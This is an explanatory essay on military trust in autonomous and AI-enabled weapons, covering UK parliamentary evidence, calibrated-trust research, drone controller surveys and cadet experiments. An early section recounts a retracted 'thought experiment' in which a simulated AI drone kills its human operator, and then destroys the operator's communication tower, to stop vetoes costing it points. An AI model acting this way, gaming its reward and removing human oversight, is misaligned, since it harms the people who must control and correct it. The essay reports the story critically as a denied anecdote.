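# Why military commanders tie trust in autonomous weapons to safety assurance and incident procedures

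## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Many armed forces already own weapons that can select and attack a target without anyone approving the shot. They are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to other weapons, for jobs such as recognising a tank in an image. They have legal and ethical reasons to make sure that such weapons are safe. Some commanders add the practical reason that their own people will refuse to rely on a weapon that nobody has shown to be safe, and will leave it switched off.

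A British general made this argument briefly on 7 September 2023, when he gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons systems. Beside him were James Cartlidge, then minister for defence procurement, and Paul Lincoln, a senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence. According to the AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Lord Hamilton of Epsom, who had once served in the ministry, brought up a newspaper story that an American AI system had killed its operator and then blown itself up during a test. He added that the Americans denied it, but asked what the ministry would do if the same thing happened to it on a simulator.

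Cartlidge declined to discuss a hypothetical. Lincoln listed the checks that any new weapon must pass before it enters service, including trials, a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the weapon is acceptably safe for a stated use) and the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy commander of UK Strategic Command, then answered the question. He said he did not know of the American incident, but that conventional weapons also go wrong sometimes and the forces have well-practised procedures for it. They hold a serious incident review or a service inquiry, stop using all similar systems until they find the cause, and apply the lessons so that the system is "safe and responsible again". He said they do this "not least because" soldiers, sailors and aviators otherwise "will not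 trust that bit of kit and will not use it".

The general gave the claim about trust and use as one of several reasons for investigating failures. In his next sentence, which began with "above all", he appealed to conscience, saying that people would not sleep at night without knowing that their equipment worked safely and responsibly.

### The story of the rogue drone

The incident behind the question never took place. In late May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He warned that AI can behave in unpredictable and dangerous ways, and described a simulation as an example, according to the South China Morning Post's *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator* (2023). In his account, a drone scored points for destroying air-defence sites, but a human operator could forbid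 an attack. The drone killed the operator because the vetoes were costing it points. After it was trained not to do that, it attacked the communication tower the operator used, as PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which* (2023) recounts. Lord Hamilton seems to have misremembered the ending as the machine blowing itself up.

The story spread worldwide on 1 June, and the next day the Air Force denied that it had conducted any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes a notice that the Royal Aeronautical Society added to its website, in which the colonel admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. But he also said that the Air Force had never run the experiment, "nor would we need to" in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

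The anecdote can support opposite lessons about trust. The War Zone's *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator in Air Force test* (2023) presented it as an example of the need to build trust in advanced autonomous weapons. In the conference summary that Full Fact quotes, however, the colonel cautions against relying too much on AI because it is easy to trick. Both lessons can apply to the same force, because how much it should trust a weapon depends on how good that weapon is.

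In *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, Nathan Wood (2023), a researcher on the ethics of war at Ghent University, argued that not much would follow if the story had been true. He wrote that the military runs tests to find such behaviour, and that a drone that fired on its operator would fail the Pentagon's review and need more work. About two months before the hearing, he also linked safety work to use, as the general later did. He argued that if public outcry over every setback pushes developers to hide mistakes, it will undermine the trust that soldiers need before they are willing to use these systems.

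### Four links in the argument

Copinger-Symes's one-sentence claim depends on several assumptions, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Assurance yields evidence of safety. Trials, analysis and review have to show how a weapon will behave where people will really use it. They may not manage this for a weapon that goes on learning, or for one that meets conditions nobody tested.
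2. Evidence yields trust. Operators have to hear of the evidence, understand it and believe it. They may go by rumour or their own experience instead.
3. Trust yields use. People who trust a weapon have to use it more than people who do not. Orders, workload or the lack of any alternative may matter more.
4. After a failure, investigation and repair restore trust. Investigators have to find the cause, engineers have to remove it, and operators have to accept that they have done so.

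The general said that without investigation and repair there will be no trust, and without trust no use. Taken strictly, this makes investigation and repair necessary for trust without making them sufficient, since sailors could still be wary after a faultless inquiry. Lincoln came closer to the idea that safety evidence gives people confidence in the first place. He told the AI in Weapons Systems Committee later that morning that personnel must be confident in the systems they use, and that the ministry must be able to certify those systems as safe and reliable.

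### Autonomous weapons, AI-enabled weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition follows US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department revised in January 2023. It includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they need no further input to attack, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Cartlidge read this definition to the committee and thought it helpful. Both he and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on American policy point out that no definition has international agreement.

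The American wording may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since.

The committee's running example was the Phalanx, a gun that many navies use to defend their ships against missiles. The crew switch it on after a commanding officer judges that there is a threat and that the gun is an appropriate response. It then works within scenarios its designers programmed, and nobody has to approve each engagement. Wood counts it as an autonomous weapon under both the American definition and that of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Cartlidge would not call it "fully autonomous", because a person had decided to activate it. He kept that term for a weapon that "could just choose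 to come on and engage". In that sense, Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to acquire any, though it does own weapons that select their own targets, including the Royal Navy's Phalanx guns. Cartlidge conceded that even an anti-tank mine raises the question of autonomy, since no person is directly involved when a vehicle sets it off. He left open whether to call it autonomous or automatic.

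An AI-enabled weapon uses AI for some function, such as recognising targets, whether or not a person approves each attack. This category overlaps with autonomous weapons, but a weapon can belong to either one without the other. The Congressional Research Service explains that the American definitions depend on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A gun with fixed programming can therefore be autonomous, while a drone that recognises tanks with a trained image model but waits for a person to approve every strike is AI-enabled but not autonomous. Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone was only AI-enabled if it needed the operator's consent for each attack, but the Pentagon would class it as autonomous if the operator could merely step in to stop it.

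A decision-support system is software that advises people on intelligence or targets but does not itself attack. The committee heard about Spotter, an image-recognition project at the Ministry of Defence. Lincoln argued for such tools on the grounds that people who are cold, wet, tired and hungry make mistakes, and that better analysis helps them decide. CSIS, however, argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

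### Trust and calibrated trust

Trust is an operator's or commander's willingness to depend on a system when its failure could cause harm. Trustworthiness is how much the system deserves that trust for a given task in given conditions. Either can change without the other. If a faulty software update impairs a missile's guidance, the missile becomes less trustworthy, but a crew who haven't heard about the update trust it as much as before.

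The standard work on the subject, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), compares definitions of trust as an attitude, a willingness or a kind of behaviour. It defines trust as an attitude, specifically a person's expectation that a machine, or another person, will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and exposed to harm. A 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which Lee and See describe as the most widely accepted, is nearer to willingness. Lee and See's main point, which holds under either definition, is that trust is distinct from the act of relying on something. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Trust, they write, "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". If trust meant use, the claim that soldiers leave distrusted weapons unused would be true by definition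 and could not be tested.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches trustworthiness. Lee and See picture it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. People above the line overtrust the system and people below it distrust it. An officer's trust is calibrated if he relies on an anti-missile gun over open sea, where trials have shown that it works, but keeps it off near civilian aircraft, where nobody has tested it. Another fault, which Lee and See call poor resolution, is trust that hardly changes when a system gets much better or worse. Some people also fail to distinguish between a system's functions, and trust a sensor to identify a ship because it is good at tracking one.

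Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, turned the same idea into arithmetic for a chatbot that they tried out on hiring, financial and legal tasks. They estimate the user's trust, H, and the system's trustworthiness, M, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and take the difference:

Δ = H − M

The user trusts the system too much if Δ is greater than a chosen threshold τ, and too little if Δ is less than −τ. Anything in between counts as well calibrated. If τ is 0.2, for example, a user at 0.9 is overtrusting a system at 0.5. Higher stakes call for a smaller τ. The paper acknowledges that nobody can observe H or M directly. Its value for M rests on an observer's judgements, so Δ is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. A commander with a new weapon has the same problem, and needs somebody to produce evidence of what the weapon can do.

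Trust can also match trustworthiness by luck. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, use a stricter definition: trust is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If a gunner trusts a sound weapon because he liked the manufacturer's film, his trust fails that test. They also argue that the concept suits well-defined problems but breaks down where goals and outcomes are unclear, because nobody can then say what the correct output would have been. Stopping an incoming missile is close to a well-defined problem, much more so than deciding whether a building is worth striking, so calibrated trust is a clearer concept for the Phalanx than for software that recommends targets.

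### Use, misuse and disuse

The usual terms for what people do with automation are use, misuse and disuse, from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Use is a person's voluntary decision to switch a system on or off, as when a ship's captain activates the Phalanx because missiles may be approaching. Misuse is relying on a system when one should not, and it implies no bad intent. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is leaving a system unused, or switching it off, when it would have helped. Some paper mill operators, for example, rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Military researchers adopted these terms early. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001),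 a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, starts from the finding that operators often both misuse and disuse automation.

In these terms, the general's warning is mostly about disuse. But a crew who refuse a weapon that has just killed its operator are showing good judgement, because the weapon in that state would not have helped them. Disuse begins when the weapon is fit for the task again and the crew still leave it off. The word "voluntary" also matters, because a sailor may switch a weapon on under orders while trusting it very little.

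### Safety, incidents and near misses

Safety assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. At the hearing, Copinger-Symes used "safe" in a rather narrow sense, to mean that the weapon does what it should and does not harm the sailor who operates it. He used "responsible" to mean that a weapon complies with the ministry's ethical principles. Safety engineers usually count harm to bystanders too, so people who agree that a weapon is "safe" may differ on whose safety they mean.

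An incident is an event in which a system causes unintended harm or behaves in an unintended way. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. One event can be both. Wood recounts that six American F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific in February 2007 when their navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications failed at the international date line, apparently because the software could not handle the change of date. The aircraft made it home, and engineers soon fixed the fault. The event was an incident because the computers shut down unintentionally, and it was also a near miss because nobody was harmed.

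## Why do armed forces say they need confidence in AI-enabled weapons?

Copinger-Symes was talking about a weapon's operators, but officials want others to trust it too. In a 2022 policy statement, the Ministry of Defence said it wanted "the public, our partners and our people" to trust its AI. Two years earlier, the British Army listed soldiers' trust in their machines, military regulators' trust in soldiers, and society's trust in the regulators. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), an academic article on how British, American and Australian defence documents use the word "trust", cites both documents.

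These groups worry about different things, so the same evidence won't convince them all. A record of successful trials may satisfy the sailor who has to switch on a gun, but it will do little to persuade a voter who thinks no machine should choose whom to kill.

### Operators who might leave it switched off

The general's point about operators is partly about waste. If a force can't persuade its people to use a weapon, it has paid for the weapon and gained nothing. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, made a similar argument in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), writing that the "issue of trust is core to DoD's success in broader adoption of autonomy" (quoted in *Trusting technology to wage war*). The study recommended ways to improve the "adoption and use" of autonomous systems and included ten example projects to demonstrate their benefits.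 The Board wanted the Pentagon to move faster. It expected autonomy to keep people out of harm's way, improve decisions when time is short and make new missions possible, as Selinger (2016) reported in *Defense Science Board Calls For Faster Adoption Of Autonomy*. If the Board was right about those benefits, distrust would lead to deaths as well as wasted money.

In February 2024, the British Ministry of Defence agreed with a Lords committee that AI-enabled equipment needs rigorous testing so that operators "can be confident in their use and effect" (*The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, 2024). It added that engineers may have to retrain and retest a model if a force starts using the system in a new setting. The Ministry was also considering regularly renewed licences for people who operate military AI.

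It is less clear how much the armed forces distrust these systems. In *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, a policy review for a British research programme, Krause (2021) called trust in such systems "underdeveloped" among the armed forces. But Krause also described the subject as badly under-researched, so the review is weak evidence that distrust keeps much equipment out of use.

When the French Army brought in machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in the parachutes. The army then made the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute chosen at random from those the machine had packed, which helped to restore confidence. A retired French colonel told this story to Balis and O'Neill (2022), who recount it in *Trust in AI*, a study for the London defence think tank RUSI. It is only an anecdote, and the machines used no AI, but it suggests that soldiers may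 find a machine more convincing when they see the person who knows it best take the same risk as they do.

Balis and O'Neill call this transitive trust, trust in a person that carries over to the machine. They think it explains much of British forces' confidence in their current decision-support systems, which are fairly simple and have few users, most of whom built the software or know the people who did. This trust will weaken as the software spreads to units that have never met its makers. French procurement rules partly address this by letting certain units deal directly with AI suppliers.

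### Commanders who answer for the result

Copinger-Symes returned to his remark about sleep later in the hearing, telling the AI in Weapons Systems Committee that people who have served for a long time have all made mistakes, and that "the reason why we sleep at night" is that they did everything they could to minimise them. On this account, a clear conscience depends on having taken care, so a commander might value a thorough safety review even after the weapon had failed, because it would show that nobody had been careless. The review would be little comfort to a crew under missile attack, who need the gun to work.

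Commanders also have to answer to others for how a weapon is used. The Ministry of Defence maintains that responsibility for using a weapon cannot be transferred to a machine. It assigns responsibility through the chain of command, the rules of engagement and "duty holding", under which particular people answer for safety. The British Army's 2020 document makes commanders "wholly accountable" for robotic and autonomous systems. An officer who doesn't know what a weapon might do is therefore taking a personal risk as well as a military one.

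American officers have made similar arguments. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Pentagon spent a great deal of time checking whether its new tools "absolve humans of the decision to inflict violence on the enemy". He called this a line the Pentagon was not willing to cross, according to C4ISRNET's *No terminators but autonomous systems vital to DoD future* (2016). In *The Devil You Know*, two serving US Navy officers, Clark and McLemore (2019), used landmines as their model. American forces in South Korea lay mines in marked and closely monitored fields, so if a mine hurts the wrong person, investigators can identify who was in charge. Clark and McLemore wanted responsibility for AI-enabled weapons to be equally clear, and they wanted trained military operators, rather than the vendor, to certify which missions a system can handle. They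 also warned that completely trustworthy AI-enabled combat systems do not exist and may never do so. If they are right, some risk will remain after every test, and a commander has to accept it knowingly.

An officer deciding whether to rely on an AI-enabled weapon needs to know how it will behave. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Balis and O'Neill cite, argues that nobody needs to trust AI itself, because engineers can build it so that people answer for its failures. This might satisfy a court or a parliament, but holding someone responsible afterwards doesn't tell the officer what the weapon will do.

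Balis and O'Neill break the commander's decision into five "trust points":

- deployment: whether this is an acceptable purpose for AI
- data: whether the information going in is sound
- process: how the system handles that information
- output: whether to believe the result
- ecosystem: whether the headquarters and the wider organisation can make proper use of it

Balis and O'Neill describe the five points of trust as multiplicative, so if trust in any one is zero, trust in the whole is zero. A commander may think well of a targeting program and still ignore it because he suspects the enemy has fed it false data. Small doubts would also compound. If trust were 0.9 out of 1 at each point, overall trust would be about 0.59. But Balis and O'Neill offer no scale for measuring trust, so the arithmetic only illustrates the idea.

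Their list shows a limit in the general's argument. Safety assurance can examine the data, the process and the output, but it can do much less for a commander who doubts that AI should do the job at all, or whose headquarters can't keep up with the speed of its results. Balis and O'Neill consider trust in the organisation the hardest kind to achieve and arguably the most important. They want forces to change how they train officers and organise headquarters, so that commanders know enough about the software to challenge it. However, they write mainly about decision-support systems, and a ship's gun that works within fixed limits may require much less reorganisation.

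### Allies who fight alongside it

Western forces expect to fight most large operations in coalitions. Cartlidge told the committee about a NATO exercise off the Outer Hebrides in which ships from Italy, France, Spain, the United States and other countries shared data on a cruise missile in flight. A crew that fires based on another navy's data is relying on equipment it has never tested. The allies may also disagree about what AI should be allowed to do. Balis and O'Neill urge governments to explain to one another how they use AI and what safeguards they have, without revealing so much that adversaries can find ways to defeat the systems.

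Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, gave a similar reason for American ethical rules, writing that building in ethics from the start helps the Pentagon keep the trust of allies and coalition partners. In early 2024, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a common certification standard for responsible AI, with British support. Britain, France, Australia and the United States also belong to the 16-country AI Partnership for Defense. A certificate could reassure a foreign ministry that the maker followed an agreed process, but a gunner would learn little from it about how the weapon performs in heavy seas.

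The Australian Army's robotics strategy suggests that the army may need AI developed in Australia to be able to trust its systems, because foreign suppliers bring risks. If every ally took that view, they would know less about each other's weapons, even though each would have more confidence in its own.

### Parliament, the public and suppliers

Ministers need the public's consent. Cartlidge told the committee that the government recognised public anxiety about AI and wanted people to have confidence in how it explored the technology. He cited the international summit on AI safety that the prime minister was to host that autumn, although defence was not on its agenda.

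In its 2024 response, the ministry called accountability to Parliament "of paramount importance" and promised to provide suitable information, if necessary through channels that protect secrets. It said that defence does not commonly consult or poll the general public, but gathers views through an ethics panel, public events, academics and civil society groups. The Lords committee had complained that the government claimed to value transparency and challenge but had yet to show it. The ministry accepted that it had more to do and promised to publish the minutes of the ethics panel's six meetings.

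Secrecy makes this hard to fix. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, asked at the 2023 hearing when the ministry would resume publishing the outcomes of its legal reviews of weapons. He said people had trusted British weapons more when it did so, and that the Americans still published theirs. Cartlidge replied that publication was subject to national security. Operators with the right clearance can read trial reports that the public will never see, so the public has to rely on Parliament or the ministry's word.

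Clark and McLemore expect public trust to depend on what happens after an accident. They want the military to have a transparent process for correcting faults and holding the right people to account. Even citizens who never see the test results can see whether anyone is held responsible for a mistake.

Suppliers can also refuse consent. In 2018 Google withdrew from a military contract after its employees objected to how the armed forces might use its technology. Balis and O'Neill cite this as an example of why commercial suppliers' views matter. The ministry wants suppliers to be more open, and said in 2024 that it would look at contract terms requiring them to disclose enough about a model, its data and its training for officials to inspect it.

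### National differences, and what Chinese analysts write

The British, American and Australian documents have much in common but differ in emphasis. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy calls trust a "fundamental, cross-cutting enabler of any large-scale use of AI". British policy speaks of "justified trust", which the Ministry of Defence hopes to earn by giving people reliable evidence of how its systems perform. The Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI, published the same year, puts more weight on speed and competition. It says that trust allows rapid adoption, which strengthens the department's competitive edge.

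Australia has funded a research centre for "trusted autonomous systems". The centre and the defence ministry's scientists produced *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* in 2020, which divides trust into competence and integrity. Competence covers matters such as testing and operator training. Integrity includes being open about one's actions, taking responsibility for them, and having a system that "intends to be ethical". Balis and O'Neill leave intention out of their own definition because today's AI has no motives to judge. The Australian version makes more sense if the integrity belongs to the people who build and command the system. A sailor could then have good reason to distrust a weapon that passes every test if he thinks his superiors would conceal its faults.

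American and Australian defence bodies also contrast their own caution with their rivals' lack of it. In 2017 the US Naval Research Advisory Committee wrote that adversaries "are almost certainly willing to tolerate less trust" in new autonomous systems. The Australian Defence Force wrote that authoritarian regimes will approach trust differently from democracies.

*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, covers 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by officers and researchers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), defence engineers and academics. Many of these writers argued for trustworthy AI in military systems, contrary to some American accounts of Chinese thinking, according to CSET's summary, *Key Takeaways China's Military AI Roadblocks*. Several doubted that the PLA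 could develop such AI, and they seemed worried that its military standards and testing were not strict enough.

Analysts writing in journals don't decide what an army fields, and the PLA might ignore them under pressure. They also worry mainly about trustworthiness, whereas the British general was talking about trust. But their concern suggests that worry about unreliable weapons doesn't depend on democratic values, since an authoritarian army has its own reasons to avoid weapons that fail.

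### Trust as a way of winning acceptance

*Trusting technology to wage war* questions the assumption made so far, that a force ought to build confidence in these weapons. It argues that armed forces use the language of trust to get people to accept weapons that they already intend to have. The documents start from the premise that a country needs autonomous systems to keep its military advantage, then say that forces can adopt such systems only if people trust them. This treats doubt as an obstacle to something necessary. The discussion then turns to designing a trustworthy weapon and leaves out political questions, such as whom the weapon will be used against and why. The article draws on the scholar Maja Zehfuss, who argues that talk of ethics has helped to legitimise war and even to increase its violence.

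Some of the official wording supports this reading. In a British policy passage that the article quotes, the "immediate challenge" is to ensure that ethical issues and questions of trust "do not impede our legitimate responsible and ethical development of AI". This wording presents the development as already ethical and the questions as a possible hindrance. The Royal Australian Navy wrote that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities", as though trust were certain to follow. Krause's review uses the phrase "closing trust gaps" about the military, which makes a soldier's reluctance sound like a defect in the soldier, when it might be a reasonable judgement about the weapon.

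Critics can also draw on research into public opinion. Krause reports considerable opposition to lethal autonomous systems in Britain and America, but it falls significantly when the question gives some context and avoids terms of life and death. A ministry could therefore win more acceptance by describing a weapon differently, without making it any safer. The ministry also invites suspicion by seeking the public's confidence while refusing to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, even though one might help the public to set limits. It said in 2024 that campaigners treat any such definition as the starting point for a ban, and that this threatens British defence interests.

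Building trust also attracts funding and business. Krause's review is part of a £33 million programme on trustworthy autonomous systems funded by Britain. Balis and O'Neill's study builds on a report by QinetiQ, a defence company that helps customers test and deploy equipment. People whose work is to build trust have some reason to find too little of it. Their findings may still be right, but their interest is a reason to want evidence from people with less at stake.

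The critique has a serious gap, which the article admits. It has not established how the language of trust affects military practice or policy, or how soldiers and the public respond to it. It also focuses on documents where such language is prominent. The quotations show how officials write about doubt, but not whether any commander has overruled a doubtful crew.

Armed forces can reply that they want trust only where a weapon deserves it. In 2016 the Defense Science Board wrote that people must be able to tell easily whether a deployed system is working reliably and "within its envelope of competence", and to take action if it is not, as FAS's *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* reports. An operator with that information can withdraw trust when the system doesn't deserve it. Several official and expert sources also warn against trusting too much, which suggests they want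 more than acceptance. A 2015 US Air Force report calls, in effect, for calibrated trust. Balis and O'Neill propose checking AI throughout its service life, as air forces do with the airworthiness of aircraft, so that people don't go on trusting a system that has become unfit.

This is a good answer about operators, because it accepts that their doubts may be correct, but it is incomplete. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted that the Board had not examined catastrophic failures of autonomous technology in any depth, and a cautious operator would most want to know about those failures. The answer also doesn't address the political objection that a weapon can work exactly as its makers promised and still serve an unjust war. Testing cannot settle whether a government should use it. A force could support the narrower claim that its weapons deserve trust by showing that it sometimes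 acts on doubts, for example by publishing cases in which it restricted or rejected a weapon because its own testers or crews did not trust it.

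## Do operators leave weapons unused when they do not trust them?

Copinger-Symes stated as fact to the Lords committee that people will not use equipment they distrust. This is hard to check because researchers can seldom watch soldiers make decisions under fire. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, and from experiments on officers and cadets whose lives were not at stake. What troops have done in combat fits the general's claim less well.

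### Ground controllers and drones

The best-known survey is about remotely piloted drones, so it only partly concerns trust in machines. Macdonald and Schneider questioned about 450 American troops in 2014 and early 2015, as they describe in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018). Some were controllers, who direct air strikes from the ground, and others were observers, who help find targets. The survey asked whether they would want a crewed or an uncrewed aircraft in various situations.

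Most respondents wanted a pilot in the cockpit when lives on the ground were at risk. Almost 90% preferred a crewed aircraft if the enemy was close and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) quotes this result in order to dispute it. The majority fell to 63% in scenarios dangerous for both the aircrew and the troops, according to *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018). In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one A-10 attack aircraft with a pilot on board than ten flown remotely.

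Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that an aircraft can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. A controller may believe that a drone can hit the target and still not want one overhead when his own patrol is 50 metres away. They could not determine how much confidence produces trust, and they did not examine whether the controllers' views of drones were accurate, so the survey cannot show whether the reluctance was a mistake.

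Surprisingly, respondents who had controlled armed drones in combat were not significantly more likely to prefer them. On average, drones made up 20% of the aircraft that respondents had controlled. Those with a higher share leaned slightly more towards drones, but a gap that large would appear by chance about 31% of the time if experience had no effect. The preference for drones doubled among controllers who had more regular contact with drone pilots than average, but this result was also not statistically significant.

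Some of the preference may have had little to do with trust. Drone pilots see the ground in sharp detail but through a "soda straw", without the wide view from a cockpit. *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats this as an engineering problem that better drones can solve. Many respondents were also fond of the A-10. Macdonald and Schneider reported in War on the Rocks that respondents named a favourite aircraft unprompted in more than 100 answers, and that it was the A-10 in 48% of those. Askonas and Howard, the latter a former controller in Iraq, add that few controllers outside special forces had a chance to work with armed drones before about 2010. They compare the question about the ten A-10s to asking a cavalryman in 1913 whether he would like ten horseless carriages or one horse.

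### What the controllers did

Anderson and colleagues, American officers, several of them drone pilots, compared these stated preferences with the record of strikes. The US Air Force's main drone wing carried out an average of 1,576 strikes a year around the time of the survey, and ground controllers directed most of them. In the Libyan city of Sirte, more than 70% of strikes by Reaper drones were "danger close", meaning that friendly troops were at significant risk of injury and their commander had to give explicit permission. Some strikes landed within 25 metres of the troops. In Manbij, in Syria, drones fired more than 300 missiles and carried out about 40% of all coalition strikes.

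Almost 90% of respondents had said they would prefer a crewed aircraft in much the same conditions. Anderson and colleagues conclude that controllers choose whichever aircraft suits the job. A Reaper's small missile can kill a gunman in an alley without killing the people next door, which a fighter's bomb often can't do.

They also criticise the survey's methods. The survey included observers, who are not certified to direct strikes. About half of the Marine Corps' controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft, who may favour fellow aircrew. Macdonald and Schneider used a "snowball" sample, in which each respondent suggests others, so they may have heard from friends who thought alike. Macdonald and Schneider themselves called their results a snapshot of that time.

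The strike figures are also limited because they do not show which aircraft the controllers could choose from. Drones stay in the air for many hours, so one may have been the only armed aircraft within reach. Anderson and colleagues reply that crewed strikes increased at the same time, and that drones' share of strikes would have fallen if troops had merely tolerated them. Their share in the region instead rose from about 7% in 2015 to 9% in 2016. But urban fighting also increased, which favoured drones regardless of how troops felt about them.

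Both sides could be right. A controller may sincerely prefer an A-10 and still use the Reaper already overhead. Such distrust would keep him from using the Reaper only when he had another aircraft to call.

Either way, the dispute is more relevant to trust in people than to trust in autonomy, because a controller speaks by radio to the drone's pilot, much as he would to a pilot overhead. He couldn't do that with a weapon that selected its own targets, so he might not come to accept it in the same way.

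### What officers and cadets say would win their trust

Later surveys asked directly about AI. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed senior officers at that college and its naval counterpart, whose students include many future American generals and admirals. His study, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a product to see which ones affect people's opinions. Each officer read nine descriptions of a war in which the US Army used a new AI-enabled technology against a powerful enemy. The descriptions varied in nine ways, including the technology's purpose, precision, degree of autonomy and regulator, and the number of civilians killed. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

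Precision had a large effect on trust, which averaged 0.59 for a moderately precise system, 0.62 for a substantially precise one and 0.70 for one with maximum precision. Officers also trusted AI more when it collected intelligence than when it carried out strikes, and when it was not fully autonomous. They gave higher ratings to technology that spared civilians, protected their own troops and contributed more to the mission. International regulation also raised trust.

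Lushenko explained in an earlier account for the Modern War Institute at West Point that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, and warned that they did not represent the American forces as a whole. Although he presents them as sceptical, even the moderately precise system scored above 0.5, the neutral point, so on average they did not distrust it. They wanted it to be better, which is different from refusing to use it. Lushenko also acknowledges that officers may have to adopt AI if politicians and their superiors order it.

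In November 2023 he ran the same experiment with nearly 500 students in the American reserve officer training programme. They were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to work with systems that misidentify targets more often, particularly when the system contributed a lot to the mission. If they would act as they answered, the next generation of officers may need less persuading to use these weapons, though some may need to be more cautious.

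Galliott and Wyatt (2020) surveyed trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy about their willingness to deploy teams of people and machines. The trainees rated the importance of 13 considerations on a five-point scale. According to Krause, worries about safety and doubts about whether a system could identify and hit the right target lowered their trust. Lower running costs, which officials often advertise, hardly mattered to them. Galliott and Wyatt recommended that officers get used to autonomous systems throughout their training, and that companies experiment with them in war games.

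The American and Australian results agree that accuracy and safety matter. This gives the general some support, since it suggests that weapons known to be unsafe would meet resistance. But the respondents only rated descriptions and did not have to decide whether to switch a weapon on.

### Trust and behaviour in an experiment

An experiment at West Point came closer to measuring behavior. In May 2025, 236 cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they believed came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from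 nine countries who had attended university.

Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested, and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or artificial made almost no difference to them. The young civilians barely reacted to the description, at 11.7% and 11.4%. So the cadets, at least, did rely less on a system that they had reason to doubt. The effect was small in absolute terms, at about four decisions in a hundred. (The paper's summary statistics give overall rates about twice as high, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, so the differences are a better guide than the levels.)

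The experiment also asked participants how much they trusted AI in general. Cadets scored 0.61 out of 1 and civilians 0.59, yet the civilians changed their answers much more often. A likely reason is that the civilians were less skilled at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, whether or not they trust its source. People's confidence in their own ability can therefore affect how much they rely on a machine as much as their trust in it does.

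Cadets answering a survey have nothing to gain or lose by taking or ignoring advice, and the task involved advice rather than a weapon. Still, the study shows why a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

### Orders, pride and exhaustion

Interviews help to explain why operators' use of a weapon doesn't always match their trust in it. For *Trust equals less death*, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) interviewed ten people in British defence and security, including pilots, engineers and army officers, for about an hour each. The sample is tiny, and a research director at the organisation they worked with helped to recruit it.

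One long-serving air force engineer said, "I trust something because I'm told to." In an organisation that runs on orders, this may describe obedience more than belief. The study found such unquestioning trust mostly among junior personnel, while pilots wanted to be sure they could take control. If a junior soldier operates the weapon and a senior officer decides whether to activate it, the officer's doubts will affect its use much more than the soldier's.

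People may also reject a system they consider sound. One analyst remarked that a person can say they don't trust something and still acknowledge that it is trustworthy. She added that many aircrew want to fly the aircraft and drop the bombs themselves. Proof of safety would not change their minds, because they object to a machine doing the job they joined up to do.

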